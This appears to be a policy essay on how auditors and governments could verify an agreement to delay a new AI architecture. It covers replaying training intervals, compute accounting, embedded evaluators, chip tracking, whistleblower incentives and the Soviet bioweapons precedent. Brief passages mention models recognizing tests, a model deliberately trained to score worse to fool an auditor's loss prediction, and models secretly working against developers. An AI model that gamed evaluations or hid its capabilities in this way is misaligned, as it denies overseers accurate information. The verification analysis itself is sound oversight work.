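So far the auditor knows only what the company plans to do. To check what it actually does, the auditor can repeat part of the training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this method as one option. During the run, the company saves 1,000 copies of the model, one about every 140 minutes, and immediately sends the auditor a hash of each. Afterwards the auditor picks three of the intervals between copies at random. For each interval, it loads the copy from the start, trains it with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the next copy. Small differences are normal, because chips don't always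 round numbers in the same way. But if the company had used another architecture, its saved parameters would not fit the declared code.

Each interval takes 10^23 FLOP, so repeating it on 1,000 H100s takes about three days. In nine days, the auditor can repeat three intervals, or 0.3% of the run. That is enough to catch a company that used the wrong architecture throughout, since any interval would reveal it.

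The auditor takes away the FLOP total, the hashes and a pass or fail result for each check, while the code, data and parameters stay in the building. The engineers may remember what they read, including the design of the network. The company can reduce the risk of a leak, but not remove it, by choosing the engineers jointly with the auditor and barring them from working for a rival for some years.

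A clean result is strong evidence that this run used the declared code and that the code didn't contain the delayed architecture. The company could still have done other work on its remaining chips, or on chips the auditor doesn't know about. The people reading the code might also fail to recognize the architecture if it was written in an unfamiliar way.

### Showing less to the inspector

Cryptographers call a hash used in this way a commitment, and Scher suggests a signed ledger of this kind for all of an organization's code. A company could then keep its code private unless the auditor had a reason to ask for a particular part, and it couldn't rewrite that part before handing it over. But a hash proves only that a file is unchanged, not that the chips ever ran it.

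To check declared work, somebody has to repeat or observe the computation. Companies in one country might let an auditor do this on their own premises, but China wouldn't let American inspectors copy its models to an American data center, and the United States would object just as strongly to the reverse. The usual proposal is a data center that both governments guard jointly after each has checked its chips and software. Neither can take anything out alone. One government sends in the code and saved copies, an agreed program compares them, and only the result leaves the data center. Like the plutonium instrument, the data center has to satisfy both the owner of the secret and the inspector.

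Two reports from July 2025 examine how this could work. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, would combine such a data center with special verification hardware in the data centers under inspection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent "layers" of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. The others rely on equipment:

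| Equipment | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Make the chips log what they run | Governments must trust the suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Sensors such as power meters | Show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did | Probably needs a trusted cluster to repeat part of the work |

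Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. They still expect a determined state could get around the equipment until researchers make substantial progress, because much of it doesn't exist yet and nobody has tested it against serious attempts at cheating. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They already assume that methods improve fast and that developers can spread training over many sites, so one large discovery shouldn't change their estimate. In June 2026, Scher still listed checking chip use among the mechanisms that need significant research first.

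To reduce the amount of code an auditor must read, Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups, for example of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The outside connections would be fast enough for answering customers' questions but too slow for groups to train a large model together. This would require physical access and monitoring, but probably only minor changes to existing equipment. In six months, 128 H100s can do about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than the 10^24 FLOP that the contract described earlier allows for test models with the new design. The auditor would therefore have to read code only for clusters that can train large models. Newer chips are faster, so their groups would have to be smaller.

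None of the special hardware will be ready in time for a six-month delay agreed in the near future. However, Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often substitute for technology. For example, inspectors who can enter a building and count the chips don't need chips that report their own location. Companies that trust a common auditor can therefore start now, while rival governments may have to wait for the equipment.

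### People on site

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher cites this as the precedent for placing auditors inside AI companies. Amodei cites bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees, and calls embedding evaluators the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable. An auditor who is on site every day can notice what an occasional visitor would miss, such as a large computing job that nobody mentioned or a team that has stopped talking about its work.

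Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR was starting work with access like that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that it can't publish but can show to evaluators. An auditor would need this kind of information to check a delay.

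Altman promised the same access at OpenAI on September 12. On November 16 the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the company chose its assessors well but that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

Critics doubt that such evaluators can restrain a company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

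The auditor's lack of authority is the most serious problem. A nuclear inspector represents an agency that can shut the plant, and the plant can't ask the inspector to leave. A delay contract could give an auditor some of the same protection, for example by fixing the auditor's access and fee for the whole period and treating a refusal to admit the auditor as a breach. Social ties between auditors and laboratory staff are harder to avoid, because few people understand frontier training runs and most of them have worked with one another.

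An auditor also needs a clear claim to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer, as auditors do in other industries. Apollo is concerned with models that secretly work against their developers, and claims about that are hard to test. A claim such as "We have trained no model above 10^24 FLOP with this architecture" is much easier to check.

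Employees could sign the same claim. Scher proposes that high-risk organizations regularly submit statements from several employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions, that no forbidden research is active or planned. The proposal is modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American public company to personally certify its financial reports. They can face criminal penalties for lying. Signed statements cost almost nothing and make it harder for a manager to order a violation quietly. But Scher thinks they would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, who would choose signatories who knew nothing about the violation or were willing to lie. A private contract also can't create criminal penalties, so companies would have to rely on dismissal and damages until a legislature created them.

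Scher also lists monitoring software on researchers' computers and secure offices where nobody may bring a personal device. These measures seem out of proportion for a six-month delay. They intrude on everyone who works at the laboratory, and Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research.

### Unexplained gains in capability

Outsiders who can't see a company's code might still detect a violation by testing its models. If a company has declared how much computing it used and promised not to use a new method, a sudden jump in ability suggests that one of those statements is false. Scher recommends this check for cases where inspectors have little access. He considers a jump a reason to investigate, not proof, because nobody can predict well how a given amount of computing and data will affect a model's abilities. Models also increasingly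 recognize tests, which makes their scores less reliable, and inspectors can't test a model that a company keeps secret.

METR's study of Anthropic gives an idea of how hard it is to explain a jump even with good access. METR was studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not whether the company was hiding a method, but this required a similar kind of investigation. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a small team examined Anthropic's records. These included figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, and test scores for unreleased models, according to METR's list, which Mowshowitz reproduces in his discussion of the study. The team also interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

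In the main analysis, scores on Anthropic's capability index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. That figure depended on how the team assumed the difficulty of test questions was distributed. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, other assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Lorica adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

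METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup. It estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October, but called this a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. If a well-informed team can't tell whether progress has sped up by 10% or almost threefold, an outsider with only test scores has little chance of identifying one hidden architecture.

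The study does show that the speed of improvement in methods can be much higher than the overall figure suggests. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that effective compute grows through better methods and through more computing. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth, measured in logarithms, and only the methods have sped up. For the total to grow twice as fast, methods have to improve three times as fast:

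½ + ½ × 3 = 2

Cotra puts the likely figure at 2.5 to 3. She works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the redacted evidence. If she is right, improvements that used to take three years now take little more than one, and an auditor will often see large gains even when nobody has broken a promise.

An auditor who has the declared code can run a sharper test by training a few small models with it and using their losses to predict the full-scale model's loss. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss this way, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. In an earlier example, a hidden tenfold gain lowered the loss from 0.76 to 0.69, a difference this test should reveal. A company could deliberately train the model to score worse, so this test should supplement the repeated intervals.

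### What METR could publish

METR's study also tested a compromise on disclosure, in which a company shows its evidence to a few outsiders who publish their conclusions. METR received more access from Anthropic than it had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The evaluators worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. They controlled their own conclusions, but Anthropic decided which evidence they could publish.

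METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Brinsa quotes METR's remark that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

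Even so, readers learned something that Anthropic's own publications hadn't made clear. The public version of the company's August risk report put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is some evidence against the claim that METR is too close to Anthropic to contradict it.

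The same compromise would work better for a delay agreement, because the auditor would mainly report whether a company had kept one promise, whereas METR had to explain a complicated judgment without most of its evidence. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but a government agency could reduce that problem by reading the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the complete METR study. A contract could avoid such a dispute by providing for access from the start.

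The study took 11 weeks, almost half the length of a six-month delay. If an auditor needed that long to arrange access and learn a company's systems, the company could finish a good part of a forbidden run in the meantime, so the auditor has to be in place before anyone makes a discovery.

### Audited accounts of computing

Code review covers only the runs that the auditor knows about. To find out whether any are missing, the auditor needs an account of what all the company's chips were doing. The AI Futures Project has designed such accounts for its proposed cap on research computing, and they would also be useful for checking compliance with a delay.

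In the plan by Dean and Larsen, each company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. For research jobs, it also records the code and data. The company converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, sorts the jobs by purpose and calculates how much time the chips were idle. It then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them. In one example, 64% of the computing goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% to customers and 7% is idle. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these figures where the law punishes false statements, eventually in their financial reports.

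Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even against such a company. That is good enough for their own purpose, because a 6% error hardly matters when a company is supposed to cut its research from 66% of its computing to 20%.

The same error matters a lot when the agreement delays a more efficient architecture. Suppose a company has the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and the error means that 6% of them, or 6,000, could be doing undeclared work. Those chips can do 10^25 FLOP in seven weeks. If the new architecture is ten times as efficient, that is enough to match the largest model in the earlier examples, which was trained with 10^26 FLOP on the old architecture. The new architecture multiplies what a company can do with any computing that the auditor can't account for,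 so a discovery large enough to delay also requires more accurate accounts.

The auditor can make up for this by using the log to choose which code to read. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe about 30 projects from outside capability research, picked at random in proportion to the computing they use. If a forbidden run made up 10% of the computing in that category, the chance of picking it at least once would be

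1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

A seven-week run would fall within three or four disclosures, so the auditor would almost certainly pick it at least once. But the auditor shouldn't rely on the company's description, since a company that mislabeled the run would also misdescribe it. The auditor should inspect the code of each project it picks and sample every category, including work for customers.

Companies could set up most of these checks for a six-month delay with existing tools. Anthropic already lets outsiders see much of the necessary information, and companies have to track their computing to run their clusters and pay their bills. The terms of access would be harder to settle. Anthropic could refuse METR's requests and redact its evidence, which is acceptable in a voluntary study. An auditor checking a delay would need the right to examine any job in the log, and the company could redact the description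 of the architecture but not the auditor's conclusion.

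## Detecting research done in secret

An auditor can find out what a company did with its declared chips by reading its code and repeating parts of its training runs. But an evader can work on the new architecture at a site the auditor doesn't know about. Scher considers three groups that might do this: governments with secret data centers, established AI companies, and academics with little money but strong convictions. All of them would need chips to test the design and people who understand it. Inspectors have to look for those chips and people, because the idea itself fits on a few pages and is easy to hide.

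### How few chips a discovery takes

The best evidence on how small a hidden project could be comes from Barnett of MIRI, who studied 36 improvements to pretraining. He drew them from Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors because the developers describe their training in detail. For each improvement, he estimated the total FLOP used for all the models in the experiments of the paper that introduced it, and recorded the speed of the researchers' hardware.

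By one estimate, all the experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The researchers ran them on one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. At the usual 40% utilization, one H100 could repeat them all in 28 hours.

The transformer is not unusual, since a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 improvements. A cap on total computing at the level of GPT-2's training run, roughly 10^21 FLOP, would also have ruled out only about half, and eight H100s can do that much computing in under four days. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices and draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as eight American homes use on average. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

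Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no FLOP, because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and can be tested without training a whole model. Some still need a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, developing ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

These figures leave out failed experiments and later work to confirm an improvement at larger scale, so the full search used more computing. But the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to economize. A hidden team would run smaller tests and abandon bad ideas sooner. Barnett therefore treats his totals as a minimum for the computing researchers used, though they may have needed less.

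Among improvements that took significant computing, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median improvement in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, far more than the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. That would help inspectors, but the forecast is less certain than the finding about past discoveries, because part of the growth surely comes from rich laboratories using the chips they have.

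### Where a project becomes visible

Small tests can't show whether a design will work at full scale. Scher cites practitioners who report that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale badly, and some of the most valuable gains depend on scale. A team that wants a powerful model therefore has to run larger tests, which take more chips. The table assumes that each run lasts up to three months at 40% utilization, and that each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power.

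| Training run | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 1 (finishes in a month) | 1.3 kilowatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 42 megawatts |

Hiding 42 megawatts from a power company would be difficult without the government's help, but many ordinary factories use 4 megawatts. An architecture ten times as efficient moves a project up one row in the table, so using the architecture that the agreement is meant to delay would make the forbidden training run much easier to hide.

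Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could register each chip at the factory. Inspectors could then count the chips in each data center and install cameras to check that none are removed. The time a newer chip takes to respond to signals from servers around the world could also show roughly where it is. A project can split a training run among several small buildings to avoid attention, but it still needs at least as many chips.

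The count would have to be very accurate. If a country had a million H100s, the 3,200 needed for a 10^25 FLOP run would be 0.3% of them. Chips break and change hands, and smugglers already move them across borders. With a 99% complete inventory, inspectors would detect a project with 32,000 missing chips but could easily overlook one with 3,200.

### When AI systems do the research

Projects that need thousands of chips have usually needed many skilled people too, but companies are automating that work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that a shortage of chips didn't limit the speedup METR found at Anthropic, though he thinks one could still slow research later. Scher expects AI to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect.

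If AI systems could replace 180 members of a secret 200-person project, only 20 people would be left who could reveal it by talking to a journalist or at a conference, working for a foreign intelligence service, or telling their families why they had moved to a remote town. But the AI systems would need chips to run on, so the project would have more hardware to hide.

Automation also helps inspectors in some ways. They could record everything an automated researcher did on monitored chips, while few people would accept such surveillance of human researchers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could train models to refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. They think a few years of work would probably make this feasible for 2024 models, but that it may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. However, a government with a secret project would use a model without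 that training.

On balance, automating research probably makes it easier to hide, because the most important evidence about secret programs has often come from people who worked in them, and automated research needs fewer people.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The treaty bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it contains no verification measures (*The Covid19 pandemic in the nexus of biological weapons control*, in German). It gives inspectors no right to enter laboratories.

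At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to build a much larger weapons program based on genetic engineering. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates that decision to between 1969 and 1971. In 1973 and 1974 the Politburo set up Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian biotechnology. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of Biopreparat's 52 sites. Davis estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height and that the Ministry of Defense employed another 15,000 at its own weapons sites. Other estimates of Biopreparat's staff are lower.

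The Soviet biological weapons program was physically much larger than an AI project with a few thousand chips would be. At least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of disease agents, and the military tested weapons in the open air on an island in the Aral Sea. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected a violation of the treaty banning biological weapons, but they couldn't demand to see the site. A senior British official at the time called any threat from biological weapons "nebulous".

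Davis, who helped question the program's first major defector for British intelligence, blames Western governments for much of the failure. After President Nixon ended the American program in 1969, specialists retired or moved to other work, and intelligence agencies closed the offices that had followed the subject. Officials were also so preoccupied with nuclear weapons that they paid little attention to anything else.

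That defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, was the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He fled to Britain in October 1989 and described an effort ten times as large as American and British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A British and American team did not visit Biopreparat sites until January 1991, when it went in secret. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's former deputy director, defected in 1992 and supplied more detail. That year President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the Convention.

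The Soviet program had tens of thousands of employees and ran for about 15 years before outsiders learned its true size. Zilinskas writes that all Soviet documents on the offensive program remain classified, and that high-level officials went back to denying it under Vladimir Putin. Foreign experts have never been inside the Ministry of Defense laboratories.

Without inspections, the United States also could not prove that it had ended its biological weapons program. The Soviet government already believed that it had not, and this belief encouraged the Soviet program, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. A delay on an AI architecture could fail in the same way if one country broke the agreement because it wrongly assumed that the other already had.

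Diplomats later drafted an inspection protocol for the Convention, but the United States withdrew its support in 2001. According to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, one reason was that American officials thought the protocol would create a false impression that inspectors could verify compliance. This concern was reasonable because permitted and forbidden biology use much of the same equipment, and it applies just as much to AI chips.

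### The chance that somebody talks

People who doubt that anyone could hide a large AI project often point out how many employees would have to keep quiet. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a chance p of reporting it in a year, and each decides independently. With n people, the chance of at least one report in t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If p, the chance that any one person exposes the project in a given year, is 1%, a project with 20 people has an 18% chance of exposure in a year, and one with 2,000 people is almost certain to be exposed. The smaller project would probably stay secret through a six-month delay, with a 10% chance of exposure, but over five years that chance rises to 63%.

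The Soviet program contradicts them. If 65,000 people worked in it for 15 years, the formula predicts nearly 10,000 reports from 975,000 person-years. Most employees probably didn't know enough to report anything, so it is fairer to count only the experts on deadly pathogens. FAS says Biopreparat had 1,000 to 2,000 of them. Even 1,000 experts would have worked 15,000 person-years, for which the formula predicts 150 reports. Western governments got one important report, from Pasechnik. That makes the yearly rate about 1 in 15,000 per expert, and at that rate even 2,000 people would have only a 12% chance of exposing a project in a year. One defection is very little evidence for a rate, but even if historians had missed ten more informants, the yearly rate would still be below 0.1%.

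One reason is that reporting was extremely difficult. Soviet citizens needed permission to travel abroad, and people who defected left their relatives within reach of the secret police. Employees who thought the Americans were doing the same had less reason to object. Those who might have objected often knew only part of what was happening, since even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to learn about high-level decisions.

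The staff also didn't decide independently. They all lived under the same police and behind the same borders, so the same pressures kept most of them quiet. Suppose there is an even chance that a government controls its people loosely, so that p is 1%, or tightly, so that p is 0.001%. A project with 2,000 people then has about a 51% chance of exposure in a year, because it is almost sure to leak under loose control and almost sure not to under tight control. Using the average p of 0.5% in the formula would greatly overstate that chance, at more than 99.9%.

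An American AI company has relatively loose control over its employees. Its engineers can resign, hire a lawyer or call a reporter, and many have friends at rival companies. More than 1,200 AI company employees signed the July statement on pacing. If a few hundred people at such a company knew about a forbidden training run, one of them would probably talk. But a rival could not rely much on leaks to expose a secret government program, even if many people worked on it.

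### What intelligence services can look for

Scher suggests that governments also look for secret research themselves by intercepting communications, recruiting informants, and tracking payments for rented chips or unusual hiring. Arms control treaties since the 1970s have allowed this kind of monitoring and forbidden countries to interfere with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, also searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared work. AI inspectors could do the same and watch for well-known researchers who suddenly stop publishing, as Flerov noticed American physicists had done during the Second World War.

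A tip is much more useful if someone has the right to investigate it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, any member can request an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, and the host may not refuse. Inspectors can also interview the staff. No government has ever requested one, perhaps because an accuser who finds nothing looks foolish. Scher would add international search warrants for AI researchers' files and computers, since research is hard to do without writing down ideas and results. He also lists lie detectors and sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for a secret project or as buyers of chips. Scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening employees.

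These methods might find a project that had to rent or buy 3,200 chips, but they would have little chance of finding eight chips in a basement.

Inspectors with strong powers can still miss a program for years. UN inspectors entered Iraq in 1991, but the Iraqi government concealed its biological weapons program until 1995. Intelligence services can also wrongly believe that a program continues. Davis reported in 1999 that the inspectors had no confidence that Iraq had given up the program. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators searched the country and found no evidence that it had continued past 1996. The inspectors' doubts were understandable after years of deception, but a false accusation about a secret AI project could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

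### Making cheating a bad bet

An agreement doesn't need certain detection to deter cheating. In the simplest model, a company that cares only about money will comply if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose 20 people at a company secretly train a model with the new architecture during a six-month delay. If the architecture is ten times as efficient, the company saves $90 million on a training run that would otherwise cost $100 million. If the architecture gives the company a lasting lead over its rivals, the gain might be $20 billion. The table gives the smallest penalty that would deter the company in each case. The first row uses the 10% chance of exposure calculated above.

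| Chance of detection | Penalty for a gain of $90 million | Penalty for a gain of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $900 million | $200 billion |
| 40% | $225 million | $50 billion |
| 90% | $100 million | $22 billion |

A contract could deter a company from cheating for the small gain. A large company could post a bond of a few hundred million dollars with a bank and lose it if it broke the agreement. Hardly any company could pay $200 billion, so the parties would need a much better chance of detection to deter cheating for the large gain.

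Auditors would also need to detect the violation early. If they find the training run before the company has a useful model, the company loses the gain and still faces the penalty. At a 40% chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter a violation then falls from 2.5 times the gain to 1.5 times.

Paying whistleblowers is one of the cheapest ways to improve the odds of detection. Scher would copy the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it collects. The commission has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, lets informants stay anonymous, and protects them from retaliation. On a $225 million penalty, the informant would get between $22 million and $68 million. If the reward raised each person's yearly chance of reporting from 1% to 5%, the chance that a team of 20 would be exposed within six months would rise from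 10% to 40%. Rewards matter most for small teams, since large ones are likely to leak anyway if people are free to talk.

Under a voluntary contract among AI companies, the reward for reporting a violation could come from the bond that the violator forfeits. Each company would also have to promise that its confidentiality agreements didn't cover reports to the auditor. To discourage invented reports, the auditor should pay only after confirming a violation.

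Under a treaty like MIRI's, countries could imprison people for forbidden research. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. But the threat of prison also gives an engineer who has joined a secret project a strong reason not to report it. American antitrust authorities solve this problem by not prosecuting the first member of a cartel who confesses, and an AI agreement should do the same.

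For whistleblowers on government projects, a cash reward is less useful than safety. Scher proposes asylum for them and their families, which would have removed one of the main obstacles in the Soviet case. Penalties are also much weaker against governments, because no court can fine a great power. The usual threat is that the other side will leave the agreement and start using the architecture too. If the cheater is far ahead by then, that threat may not outweigh the gain from cheating. A treaty between rivals therefore depends more on catching a violation while it is still small than on punishing it afterwards.

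### What outsiders could tell from OpenAI's models

A company that secretly used a better architecture might give itself away through the models it produced. When OpenAI published its pretraining losses on November 22, 2026, it became possible to check how well outsiders had been following the company's progress. OpenAI wasn't breaking an agreement or known to be hiding a new architecture, but it hadn't published these figures before.

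Cotra and Denain of METR, with their colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report that an editor checked. The public saw the change in the trend about nine months after it began, when a six-month delay would already have ended.

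Outsiders couldn't calculate the losses, because OpenAI releases its models only after further training. They could test the finished models, but two broad indexes of AI capability show no matching change in early 2026. In December, METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this. Before 2026, OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in how well they used long outputs, for example to reason before answering. Afterwards, they may have improved mainly in pretraining. Test scores would then have kept rising steadily. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, had found a speedup in three of four public measures, but that speedup coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Public tests could therefore show faster progress, but they didn't reveal the later change in pretraining.

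gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information largely explains the change. It was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary improvements and used the chips it had accumulated in the meantime. This is plausible, and if it is right, the steep fall was a case of overhang and needed no great discovery. But it is easier to fit such hints together afterwards, and a company that was breaking an agreement would tell its president not to drop them.

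Outsiders can't say how much OpenAI's methods improved, even if they know the losses. With the exponent Gundlach and colleagues measured for small transformers, the drop in loss from about 0.90 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 corresponds to a 33-fold increase in effective compute if the lowest possible loss is 0.40, but an 800-fold increase if it is 0.60. The exponent may also differ for OpenAI's models and test text. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

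To separate the contribution of methods from that of chips, one would need to know how much computing went into each model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for a plot of the same losses against training FLOP, which would show this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies already use such data to measure their yearly gains, by comparing each new model with the curve for last year's methods.

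A gain measured in this way might come from better data rather than a new architecture. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. With 10^19 FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold, while better models and training procedures improved it 3.7-fold. Improvements in architecture can matter more in larger runs, so the proportions may be different at the frontier. But a company accused of secretly using a new architecture could credibly reply that its gain came from better data.

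An auditor could test that reply by training small models with the company's new data and the old architecture. The auditor would need the data, losses and FLOP for each model, supplied in confidence as each run finished. Kaplan noted that laboratories rarely share this kind of data, and Pachocki admitted that publishing the losses "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". With regular private reports, an auditor might have noticed OpenAI's change of pace within weeks. A government project that never released a model would provide neither reports nor test scores, so its rivals would have to look for missing chips or rely on a defector.
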